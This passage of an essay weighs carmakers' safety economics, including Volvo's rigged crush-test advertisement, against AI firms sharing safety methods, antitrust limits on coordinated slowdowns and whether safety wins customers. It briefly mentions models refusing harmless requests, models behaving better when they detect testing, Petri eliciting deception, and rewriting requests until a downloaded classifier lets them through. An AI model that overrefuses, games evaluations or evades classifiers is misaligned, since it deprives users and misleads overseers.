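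P<sub>r</sub> is the change in the cost per mile of owning the car when the risk of death per mile rises slightly. F<sub>r</sub> is the corresponding change in fuel used per mile, and G is the price of fuel. A riskier car is cheaper to own and uses less fuel, so both changes are negative and the minus sign makes the total positive.

Suppose a safer car costs 2 cents more a mile to own and 1 cent more a mile in fuel, and prevents five deaths per billion miles. Its buyers pay an extra $30 million over those billion miles, or $6 million for each life saved. A researcher who left out fuel would get $4 million.

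*Age, autos, and the value of a statistical life*, a later study of which vehicles Americans choose, objects more broadly that the two older studies do not control for unmeasured factors linked to both risk and price. An expensive car may have a stronger body and a quieter cabin, for example, and the method can count what buyers pay for quiet as payment for safety. The study's own estimates range from $1.5 million to $19.2 million, depending on the buyer's age. Because they vary so much, a carmaker can learn little from an average about how many of its customers would pay for a particular device.

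The spread of airbags allowed a better comparison. In their 2012 working paper *New Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life*, Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner compared used cars from the last model years without airbags with cars of the same model from the first years that had them. The cars were otherwise nearly identical, though those with a driver's airbag were about 13 percentage points more likely to have anti-lock brakes. Per million vehicles, driver's airbags prevented about 20 driver deaths a year and passenger airbags about four passenger deaths.

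The researchers estimated that a driver's airbag added between $2,020 and $7,840 to the price of a used car in 1991, in 2010 dollars. The premium then fell by between $328 and $1,076 a year, and in some of the estimates it was negative by the early 2000s. When few cars had airbags, the keenest buyers set the price. As airbags became common, sellers also had to find buyers who cared less about them. The 1991 figures are less certain than the later ones because the price data begin in 1993, so the researchers had to project the trend backwards.

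Rohlfs and colleagues estimated how much different buyers valued the airbag by following the premium as it fell. The working paper put the median value of a statistical life between $7 million and $13 million. In the published version, Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner (2015) narrowed the range to between $9 million and $11 million, but warned that the estimates were imprecise. Many buyers placed a negative value on airbags, probably out of distrust. News that airbags had killed children and short drivers spread widely in 1996 and 1997.

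Buyers paid about as much for a passenger's airbag as for a driver's, although the passenger's prevented only a fifth as many deaths. They may have wanted equal protection for their families, or had only a vague idea of the risks. Either way, the premium is better evidence of what people would pay for an airbag than of how much they valued a specific reduction in risk.

### What an airbag was worth to its buyer

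A carmaker could use these estimates to work out what a buyer would pay for a safety feature. Suppose an airbag cuts a driver's risk of death by 1 in 100,000 a year for ten years, or about 1 in 10,000 in total. A buyer who values a statistical life at $5 million should be willing to pay one ten-thousandth of that, or $500.

The same calculation works for the airbags GM sold in the 1970s, which protected front passengers as well as the driver. Atkinson and Halvorsen's estimate is about $1.65 million in 1975 dollars. According to Rohlfs and colleagues, airbags on both sides prevent about 24 deaths a year per million vehicles, and a car lasts about 15 years. Most people value protection this year more than protection ten years from now, so the table includes a version in which each year's benefit counts for 10 percent less than the previous year's.

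| | Simple example | GM's option, 1975 | Driver's airbag, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented a year, per million vehicles | 10 | 24 | 20 |
| Years of use | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Value of a statistical life | $5 million | $1.65 million | $4 million |
| Value of the airbag | $500 | about $590 | about $1,200 |
| Value if later years count for less | about $310 | about $300 | about $610 |
| Price | – | $200–300 | $500 |

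The 1990 price comes from surveys that Rohlfs and colleagues cite, in which 29 percent of consumers said they would pay an extra $500 for an airbag. By 1992, the share had risen to 44 percent. The calculation suggests that an airbag was worth slightly more than $500 to a typical buyer. Insurance discounts helped a little. *Selling safety*, a New York Times report (Judge 1990), put them at $10 to $35 a year for most drivers with airbags, which would add roughly $75 to $265 over the life of the car.

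GM's airbag was worth about what GM charged for it, but GM lost $250 on each one. To break even, it would have needed to charge about $450 to $550, and a typical buyer had reason to refuse at that price. This estimate probably understates the airbag's value, because it ignores injuries and uses death rates from the 1990s, when roads were safer than in 1975. Even so, a device like this could be worth having but hard to sell at a profit while few factories made it.

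### Selling a whole brand on safety

By 1990 carmakers had largely stopped saying that safety didn't sell, the lesson they had drawn from Ford's 1956 sales. Judge reported that Ford's customers had ranked safety near the bottom of a dozen selling points in 1981, and that by 1989 it was the only one that had moved up. Analysts attributed the change to baby boomers, who made up half of all car buyers and now had children. Lee Iacocca, who had said in 1972 that safety doesn't sell, appeared in Chrysler's advertisements for airbags.

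In something close to an experiment, Cadillac advertised anti-lock brakes and reinforced side-door beams in ten markets and kept its usual appeal to luxury elsewhere. Sales rose twice as much in the ten markets. The equipment was the same everywhere, and Cadillac had sold some of it for years without mentioning it, so the test measured the effect of the advertising rather than the features. But a rise twice as large could mean 2 percent instead of 1, and Cadillac reported the result itself. The comparison would also be too favourable if Cadillac chose markets where it expected to do well.

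Volvo had gone much further, spending more than half of its advertising budget on safety. Its message was that people could often walk away from a serious crash in a Volvo. A Ford executive told Judge that other companies promoted one device at a time, while Volvo promoted the safety of the whole car. A brand promoted this way can keep its appeal when rivals copy any single feature.

Volvo credited this advertising for a rise in its American sales in 1989, when other European carmakers' sales fell substantially. The contrast suggests that the advertising may have helped, but Volvo had advertised safety for years, so the theme itself can't explain why 1989 was better than 1988. Volvo had also recently increased its safety advertising, but spending more on advertisements about something else might have worked as well.

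Advertising safety did not quickly fix Chrysler's finances either. *'Safety' is the buzzword* (1991), an Associated Press article printed in The Daily Tar Heel, described Chrysler as the American carmaker that advertised safety most aggressively and the one in the most financial trouble. To win sales, Chrysler was keeping its price increases below 2 percent, compared with about 3 percent at GM and 3.7 percent at Ford. It might have sold even fewer cars without the airbags, but it evidently did not think they let it raise prices faster than its rivals.

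The costs of adding safety features were easier to see than the returns. American carmakers raised their 1990 prices by an average of $805, compared with $205 for Japanese cars, most of which had cheaper automatic belts. The American companies blamed their airbags for the difference. That explanation suited them because it made a price rise sound like a benefit to the customer.

### Crash ratings and careful drivers

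Independent ratings should help a safe brand by giving buyers a reason to believe its advertisements, but their effect on sales is hard to isolate. The US government retests a model after its structure or safety equipment changes, according to *Age, autos, and the value of a statistical life*. A better rating therefore often comes with a redesigned car, and the new styling or engine may account for any rise in sales. A convincing study would need to follow models whose ratings changed without a redesign, for instance because testers introduced a harder test.

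Carmakers behave as if ratings matter. Many improved their automatic braking beyond what the 2016 pledge required when IIHS toughened the criteria for its awards. This is evidence that the companies believed ratings influenced customers, but it doesn't show whether ratings changed what customers bought.

Around 1990, Volvo could advertise a different kind of rating. IIHS had found that drivers of Volvo's most expensive models had exceptionally low death rates. Death rates from real roads are more persuasive than a laboratory test, but they reflect the drivers as well as the car.

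Rohlfs and colleagues found that families whose cars had airbags were slightly older, earned more and had about half a year more schooling than other families. A company that spends half its advertising budget on safety probably attracts buyers who are even more cautious, and its most expensive models also attract middle-aged people with money. Vehicles in the airbag study averaged about 109 driver deaths a year per million vehicles. If Volvo's customers were 30 percent less likely than average to die in any car they drove, Volvos would have a rate of about 76 even if they were no safer than other cars.

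The low rate would then appear in the next advertisement and attract more cautious drivers. In this way, a reputation can outlast the car's technical lead. Volvos may still have been safer than other cars, and HLDI's comparison among Volvos suggests that City Safety, at least, made a real difference.

### The reinforced Volvo

Volvo damaged its credibility in 1990 with a television advertisement in which a monster truck drove over a row of cars and crushed every roof except a Volvo estate's. The production crew had reinforced the Volvo with steel and wood and weakened the roof supports of some of the other cars. Texas's attorney general investigated, and Volvo withdrew the advertisement that November and published notices correcting it.

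The Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising in the United States, charged that the demonstration was deceptive. In 1991 Volvo's American subsidiary and its advertising agency each agreed to pay $150,000 to settle the case.

Buyers had no way to tell that the demonstration was rigged. The payments were small for a carmaker, so the main deterrent was the loss of trust. Yet for decades afterwards, Volvo remained the brand many people associated with safety. The United States had entered a recession in July 1990, so Volvo's sales there in the following months can't show how many customers the scandal drove away.

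### The commercial record of Volvo, Saab and Mercedes

Volvo's reputation for safety has survived much larger changes in its business than the advertising scandal, but it did not protect the company's value. Ford bought the car company in 1999 for $6.45 billion and agreed in 2010 to sell it to Geely, a Chinese carmaker, for $1.8 billion. Both prices covered factories, dealers, models in development and debts as well as the brand, and the second deal came soon after a financial crisis.

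Under Geely, Volvo's annual sales more than doubled from about 335,000 cars in 2009, but remained less than 1 percent of the world's new cars. Its profits then collapsed. Volvo Cars' *Strategy Update 2026* (2026) gives the figures for 2025 and 2026, and an earlier version of the company's investor page gives those for 2024.

| | 2024 | 2025 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars sold | 763,400 | 710,000 | 141,300 |
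| Revenue, SEK billion | 400.2 | 357.3 | 66.9 |
| Operating income, SEK billion | 22.3 | 0.3 | −5.6 |
| Operating margin | 5.6% | 0.1% | −8.4% |

Volvo's operating income fell from about SEK 29,000 per car in 2024 to about SEK 400 in 2025. Its reputation for safety can hardly have changed that much in a year. Accounts of the company's 2026 loss don't mention safety either. *沃尔沃新增50亿瑞典克朗成本削减计划* (孙, 2026), an article in China's National Business Daily, attributes the loss mainly to a price war in China and to American tariffs and weaker incentives for electric cars. Volvo also wrote down its American fuel-economy credits by SEK 1.1 billion.

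Padeanu reports in *Volvo Blames 'A Very Tough Environment' As It Cuts Another 2,500 Jobs* that Volvo's revenue in China fell by almost half in a year. The company is cutting 2,500 more jobs, about 6 percent of its workforce. Whatever value Chinese buyers placed on Volvo's safety did not outweigh the much lower prices of local cars.

If Volvo had added equipment costing SEK 3,000 to every car in 2024 without raising prices, it would have had to sell about 11 percent more cars to earn the same total profit, assuming each extra car earned only the average profit. The true figure would be lower, because extra cars usually earn more than the average once the factories and designs are paid for. Few single features are likely to raise a carmaker's sales by even 5 or 6 percent.

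Saab, Sweden's other carmaker, also built its name partly on safety. In 1997 it introduced a head restraint that moves forward in a rear collision to reduce whiplash. GM bought half of Saab's car business around 1990 and the rest in 2000, then sold it to Spyker, a small Dutch sports-car maker, in 2010. Saab went bankrupt in December 2011. It had sold far fewer cars than Volvo, so it had to spread the cost of each new model over fewer buyers.

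Saab's failure shows that building safe cars is not enough to keep a carmaker in business. It is weaker evidence of whether safety helped. Saab might have failed sooner without it, and Volvo might have stayed independent for longer if it had put the money it spent on safety into making cheaper or better-looking cars.

Mercedes's success is hard to attribute to safety, because its customers also paid for comfort, engineering and prestige. The company introduced ABS and stability control and remained successful, and The Daily Tar Heel reported in 1991 that it had a reputation for some of the safest vehicles on the road. But even if Mercedes had charged twice what its first airbag and belt tensioner cost to make, the gain would have been too small to see in the price of an S-Class.

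Statistics don't easily separate what buyers pay for safety from what they pay for luxury. *Age, autos, and the value of a statistical life* classes Mercedes, but not Volvo, as a luxury brand. If a researcher treats luxury brands as a separate group, anything extra that buyers pay for safety across all those brands will look like payment for luxury. The same extra amount paid for a Volvo might look like payment for safety.

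To measure what Volvo earned from its reputation for safety, a researcher would need to compare it with a company that had similar cars, prices, dealers and costs but no such reputation. Saab resembled Volvo in several ways, but it promoted safety too. Mercedes sold more expensive cars, and most of Volvo's other competitors were far larger. Volvo stayed in business for decades while selling safety, but it still had heavy losses. Without a suitable comparison, researchers can't tell whether it earned more or less than it would have with ordinary advertising and equipment.

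### When rivals catch up

The first carmaker to offer a safety feature can charge more for it only while few other cars have it, as the shrinking premium on airbags shows. Volvo has also lost its lead in automatic braking, now that nearly all new American cars have the feature. Anti-lock brakes were spreading to cheaper cars by 1991, when GM announced a less expensive system for its lower-priced models.

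Volvo therefore has to keep finding new features to stay ahead, and each has to be worth its cost. Its most ambitious recent attempt was lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Volvo made it standard on two expensive electric models, the EX90 and the ES90. Smy reports in *Volvo drops safety tech it said could reduce serious crashes* that the company had said lidar could reduce serious crashes by up to 20 percent.

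Volvo first decided to make lidar optional from 2026, then removed it altogether from that model year. Volvo said its supplier, Luminar, had failed "to meet its contractual obligations" (Jalopnik, *Volvo Ends Relationship With Luminar, Drops Lidar For 2026 Models*). Luminar disputed this. It had already claimed significant damages from Volvo and stopped committing further sensors (Electrek, *Volvo set to ditch lidar for 2026 and Luminar is big mad*, 2025). Luminar confirmed on 14 November 2025 that Volvo had ended the contract.

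The dispute explains why Volvo finally removed lidar better than it explains why Volvo had earlier made it optional. Volvo said it made lidar optional partly to limit its dependence on the supplier, but also to meet customer demand and offer the cars to more people. S&P Global's *Volvo reverses lidar commitment for EX90 and ES90 models amid Luminar fallout* also cites demand and a limited supply of sensors. Volvo probably concluded that many of its customers, who had chosen a brand known for safety, would not pay for the sensor if they had a choice.

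Volvo's fears about supply were reasonable. Luminar filed for bankruptcy protection in December 2025, though losing Volvo, its best-known customer, must have contributed. The cars lost lidar but kept their other sensors, and Volvo had announced the ES90 with five radars, seven cameras and twelve ultrasonic sensors. The 20 percent figure was Volvo's own forecast, and the company withdrew lidar before enough cars had it to check the forecast against insurance records.

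## Whether AI developers share safety methods as Volvo shared its belt

Volvo let other carmakers use its belt patent for free. AI developers give away safety methods too, mostly as research papers and free software, and rivals have adopted some of them within a year. Most of the well-documented examples come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the American companies that make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In September 2026 their leaders publicly supported slowing AI development together, but a coordinated slowdown raises much harder legal questions than sharing a method does.

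### What a free method saves a rival

Alignment means getting an AI system to behave as its developers and users intend. The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance from making one safe. Part of the tax comes from the research that produces a method, which a company does once. The rest recurs each time the company applies the method to a new model, which can use computing power and staff time, delay the release or make the model refuse harmless requests. When one company publishes a method, its rivals avoid most of the research cost but still incur the rest of the tax when they apply it.

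Suppose a safety method costs $30 million to develop and $10 million to apply to each model, and a company expects each safer model to bring in $15 million through extra sales and avoided lawsuits. The company would have to apply the method to more than six models to profit from developing it. If a rival publishes the method, the company gains $5 million on each model, including the first. But if it expects only $8 million per model, it won't apply the method even when the research is free.

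OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Clark, described safety as a collective action problem. Each company might prefer to release only safe systems, yet fear that a less careful rival would reach the market first. They suggested making precautions cheaper and easier so that companies would be less tempted to skip them, and sharing safety methods for free helps with that. But they also thought companies needed confidence that their competitors would take the same care. Sharing methods doesn't provide that confidence, because a company can read a rival's paper without acting on it.

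### Training from human feedback and written principles

The most widely copied method began as joint work between two competitors, OpenAI and Google's DeepMind. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips of a program's behavior. A second program learned to predict which clip people would prefer, and the first then learned to act in ways that the second predicted people would like.

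Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used human feedback to train language models in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). They paid contractors to write good answers and to rank the model's answers. People preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest model, the extra training took less than 2 percent of the computing power used to build GPT-3. The trained models did worse on some standard language tests, which the researchers called an alignment tax. They reduced this loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the extra training.

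OpenAI published the method but kept the trained models. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, described its own version the same year. It released about 170,000 human comparisons under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell them. In 2023, Meta reported training its Llama 2 models with human feedback.

Anthropic then replaced much of the human rating with written principles. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to a short list of rules. A model, instead of a person, then judged which of two answers fitted the rules better. Within a year, Google's technical report on the first Gemini models described training "loosely inspired" by this method, with Google's content policies as the rules.

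Later methods also use written rules. In 2024 OpenAI described "deliberative alignment", which teaches a model the text of its safety policies and trains it to reason about them before answering. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude and gave up its copyright in the text, so any rival can use it word for word.

### Free tools for testing and inspecting models

Developers have also shared ways to look inside a model. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that separates this mixed activity into features, each closer to a single idea. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published a detailed demonstration, *Towards Monosemanticity*, in October 2023. OpenAI had applied the technique to GPT-4 by June 2024, and Google DeepMind released hundreds of sparse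 autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models that July. Anthropic shares credit for the technique with researchers elsewhere who had been developing the same idea.

In 2025 Anthropic released software for tracing how such features influence one another as a model produces an answer. Its examples used small models from Google and Meta. Anthropic also released Petri that year, a tool in which one model plays a user and tries to elicit deception or other bad behaviour from the model being tested. Another model then grades the conversations. Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models, including some from OpenAI and Google. A testing tool can therefore be useful even if the tested model's developer never adopts it.

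OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, also from 2025, is a pair of models that check posts against a website's own written policy. The model takes the policy and a post as input, and outputs whether the post breaks the rules and why. The website can change its policy without retraining the model.

Google released the code for its text watermark, SynthID Text, in 2024. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing among likely next words. The watermark uses a secret key to score those words and makes the model more likely to choose high-scoring ones. Anyone with the key can check whether a passage contains more high-scoring words than chance would produce. Translating or thoroughly rewriting the passage makes the watermark harder to detect.

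| Release | Terms | Documented users outside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (OpenAI and DeepMind) | Published papers | Anthropic, Meta |
| Written principles (Anthropic) | Published paper | Google |
| Circuit-tracing software (Anthropic) | MIT licence | Neuronpedia, a research website |
| Petri (Anthropic) | MIT licence | UK AI Security Institute |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | Apache 2.0 licence | Discord, which tested it before release |
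| SynthID Text (Google) | Apache 2.0 licence | Hugging Face, which distributes it |

The Apache licence includes written permission to use the contributors' patents in the software. Nobody has produced a comparable document for Volvo's belt. But there is stronger evidence that large rivals use the released training methods than that they use the software. A competitor may be using the tools privately, since neither licence requires it to say so.

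### Testing each other's models and sharing warnings

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's publicly available models. They wanted to find problems that each had missed when testing its own models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). Both published results on 27 August. OpenAI reported that Claude models refused up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of how often models make up facts, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse.

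The two companies exchanged access and findings, not a finished method that either could install. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) that they may have left out unreleased models because they feared regulators. They also had a commercial reason, since neither would want its main competitor to study a product before launch.

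Other exchanges go through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI formed in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced a voluntary agreement among its members to share information. Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that very little about how the agreement works is public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a warning from one member has led another to fix anything.

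One reported use of the Forum serves its members' commercial interests as well as safety. In comments to regulators, the International Center for Law & Economics cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to detect adversarial distillation, in which someone uses an advanced model's outputs to build a copy. A copy may lack the original's safeguards, and it also competes with the original for customers.

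### Where the comparison with a belt breaks down

Patents seldom stop one AI developer from using another's safety method. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. Anyone could examine Bohlin's belt, but a chatbot's users see only its answers. The training data, the graders' instructions and the failed experiments stay inside the company. A paper supplies some of this, but a rival still needs skilled staff to work out the rest and enough computing power to use the method.

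Carmakers could also fit the same belt design to almost any car, whereas a safety method may need reworking for each AI model. Training Google DeepMind's sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 took about 15 percent as much computing power as training the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Because the autoencoders fit particular models, a company that builds a new model has to train new ones. The method of training models with human feedback transfers more easily, but a company must still carry out the training for each model.

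Rivals also have less evidence for judging an AI safety method than carmakers had for judging Volvo's belt. Volvo could compare injuries among belted and unbelted people in 28,000 accidents. An AI developer can count how often a model refuses a dangerous request, but that doesn't show how the model will behave in untested situations. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Anti-lock brakes did well on test tracks but fell short of expectations in traffic, and laboratory tests of AI models could mislead in the same way.

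Training models on human feedback probably spread quickly because it made them more useful as well as safer. Companies had a commercial reason to pay for it, which they might not have for a method that only prevents rare harms. But by publishing it, OpenAI also helped its competitors build better products, whereas Volvo's belt did not help other carmakers build faster cars. Publishing the method may have sped up the race that Askell, Brundage and Clark had worried about.

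Publishing a defence can also help people who want to defeat it. Someone who downloads a safety classifier can rewrite a forbidden request until the classifier lets it through, then try the result on a website that uses the same classifier. Google's watermark reduces this problem because each user of the code sets a secret key. A company may have good reason to withhold the details of other defences, but outsiders will then find it hard to tell whether it is being careful or protecting a commercial secret.

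### Whether antitrust law deters safety cooperation

An AI developer can publish a paper without an agreement with its rivals, just as Volvo opened its patent without one. Competition law becomes relevant when rivals act together. The main American law, the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A few kinds, such as price fixing, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without considering the reasons for them. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

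Felstead argues that legal uncertainty deters even cooperation that courts would probably allow. A company that loses an antitrust case may owe three times the damage it caused, so its lawyers have reason to be cautious. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which had described the kinds of cooperation they were unlikely to challenge. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), the agencies were working on new guidelines by July.

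The evidence for this deterrent comes largely from the companies. Anthropic has said that clearer rules would help determine whether AI developers can work together on safety standards. Members of the Forum reportedly did not know what they could lawfully share about distillation. These statements are plausible, but the companies benefit from looser rules. Despite their doubts, they tested each other's models and shared information through the Forum. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*).

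Other lawyers see more room for joint safety work under existing law. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* describes several legal routes, with different degrees of protection and oversight. In his newsletter The Monopoly Problem, the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp recommends one of the oldest, a standard-setting organisation (*Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, 2026). About 600 private bodies already set standards in the United States, for products from electrical equipment to building materials. Courts usually accept reasonable standards, and members may agree not to use a product that the organisation has found unsafe.

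Hovenkamp also describes how companies have abused such bodies. Makers of steel electrical conduit packed a vote at the National Fire Protection Association to keep plastic conduit out of its building code, regardless of its merits. After the association reversed the decision under antitrust pressure, plastic conduit spread rapidly. Established AI developers could write a safety standard that suited their own models and excluded a newcomer's.

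Congress has reduced the antitrust risk for some joint work. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act puts qualifying research ventures under the rule of reason and limits damages to the harm done. In 2015 Congress also exempted companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyber threats. Felstead would extend these protections to AI safety, or have the Justice Department review particular proposals in advance. The research act does not cover agreements to restrict output, so it would not protect companies that agreed to stop building models.

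### Sharing a method and agreeing on a pace

A company that uses a rival's safety method can still release its models whenever it likes. But if companies agree to slow down, customers wait longer for new products, and courts have traditionally treated agreements to limit output as among the worst antitrust violations. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines a scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023, in which developers would test models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models until the danger had been dealt with.

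| Arrangement | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, who can trigger pauses | Easier to defend, but one company's failure can still halt another's work |
| Companies formally agree to pause together | High, and possibly illegal per se |
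| A law orders companies to pause | Largely removed |

A company that pauses alone may fall behind. An agreement would work better if members had to notify one another, allow inspections and accept penalties for cheating, but those terms would also prove to a court that an agreement existed. A safety motive is not a reliable defence either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. The Institute for Law & AI's *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* presents a professional body as more promising, like those for doctors and lawyers but with ethical rules that forbid members to build unsafe AI. Courts could review such rules more leniently if they did not directly affect prices or output.

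Hovenkamp also thinks courts are unlikely to accept a bare agreement to restrain innovation, and he cites the 1969 smog-control case as evidence. The case is weak authority because it ended in a settlement, but the settlement terms made the same distinction between sharing research and agreeing on a pace.

The question reached court in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down together. He asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported his proposals the same day. Altman added that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

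Six days later, four paying chatbot users sued the companies, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They hope to represent subscribers nationwide and allege that the leaders made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of paid subscriptions. The plaintiffs do not object to any company slowing down on its own, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

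The plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies agreed to something. Four executives who support the same idea in public on the same day may simply share an opinion. The reported allegations do not specify how much each company would slow down, for how long, or how the others would check. The smog-control complaint was more specific and alleged agreed dates for installing particular devices.

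Officials and critics have also questioned the companies' motives. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought the combination could protect established firms from new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies asking Congress and regulators for a broad one.

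Some politicians and lawyers have been more receptive. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that earlier in 2026 senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, which Congress was still negotiating. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that state governments can authorise safety coordination themselves. Courts have long exempted conduct from federal antitrust law if a state clearly authorises and actively supervises it, so public officials would have to oversee whatever the companies agreed.

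In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts how the law should treat competitors who agree that safety requires slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes their answers without names. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries had a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected to letting antitrust officials weigh lost competition against safety, arguing that this was outside their expertise and could lead to exceptions for many other social goals. A third wanted the government to regulate AI directly, arguing that the major developers had shown they would not put safety first on their own.

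The Chamber asked about pace, so the experts' caution has little bearing on sharing test methods or software. But one of them thought, as Hovenkamp does, that a standard-setting organisation might handle safety concerns under present law.

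## Whether AI developers gain customers by being seen as safe

AI developers that can't lawfully agree to slow down can still compete on safety. If customers prefer the safer product, other developers must improve theirs or lose sales. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top" and has argued for it more openly than its rivals have. Anthropic's sales have grown very fast. But its models have also been among the most capable on the market, and in February 2026 it weakened its promise to pause work on models it could not make safe.

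### The race to the top

In Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 Time profile, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described the company's bet: "we will show in business that a safer technology makes more money". Dario Amodei hoped that competing this way would push other developers to make similar commitments and eventually lead to binding rules.

Anthropic's main commitment was its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, a set of if-then rules. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. It also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

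The policy influenced competitors. Anthropic (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that California, New York and the European Union have started to require something like them. Meta took 17 months to adopt one. But this doesn't show that safety attracts customers, because a company can publish a safety framework to satisfy governments or its own staff without having lost any customers to a safer rival.

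Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back for more safety tests. About three months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Perrigo thinks the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, though it also convinced many people who work on AI safety that the company meant what it said.

### What business customers say they want

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. Its president, Daniela Amodei, argued in a Stanford interview (McDowell, 2026) that businesses avoid risk and don't want a model that makes things up or produces harmful answers. She said that safety and commercial success had been entirely aligned until recently.

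In *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, Kahn (2025) quotes Nick Johnston of the software company Salesforce, who said that Salesforce's customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it towards Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure. Salesforce has invested in Anthropic, so Johnston is not a neutral source, but Kahn adds that independent safety benchmarks support the customers' view.

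Kahn gives four other companies' reasons for using Claude, and all of them concern performance. Figma chose Claude for a design product because it wrote better code. IBM liked its ability with old programming languages, and Microsoft found it better at spreadsheets and presentations. The drug company Novo Nordisk built a system around Claude that compiles clinical trial reports in 10 to 15 minutes instead of 12 to 15 weeks.

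It is hard to tell whether safety wins customers, partly because "safe" can mean several things. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, told Kahn that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to follow instructions and rarely invent facts. That is close to what a buyer would call quality. A bank that wants accurate answers may choose the same model as a bank worried about biological weapons, and the two sales look the same in Anthropic's accounts.

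Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* cites a survey of 820 decision makers in the first half of 2026, in which the leading measures of success for AI were higher productivity (55 percent) and lower costs (51 percent). These answers describe how companies judge AI after buying it. A company could still rule out models it thought unsafe, then choose among the rest based on productivity.

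### Downloads after the Pentagon dispute

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Within days Anthropic's Claude topped Apple's App Store download charts, according to Axios (*Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*).

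The surge is better evidence than Anthropic's revenue, because it seems to have followed the news rather than an improvement in the product. But the new users may have come because they approved of the company's stand on surveillance, disliked the administration, or had just heard of Claude for the first time, not because they thought Claude was safer to use than ChatGPT. Anthropic had announced its weaker safety policy at about the same time, and the new users either didn't know about it or didn't mind.

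The surge did not make Claude a mass-market product. eMarketer's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* forecast that 5.4 percent of American internet users would use Claude weekly in 2026, compared with 30 percent for ChatGPT. It also put businesses' share of Anthropic's sales at 80 percent, so even a lasting rise in consumer downloads would affect only a small part of the company's revenue.

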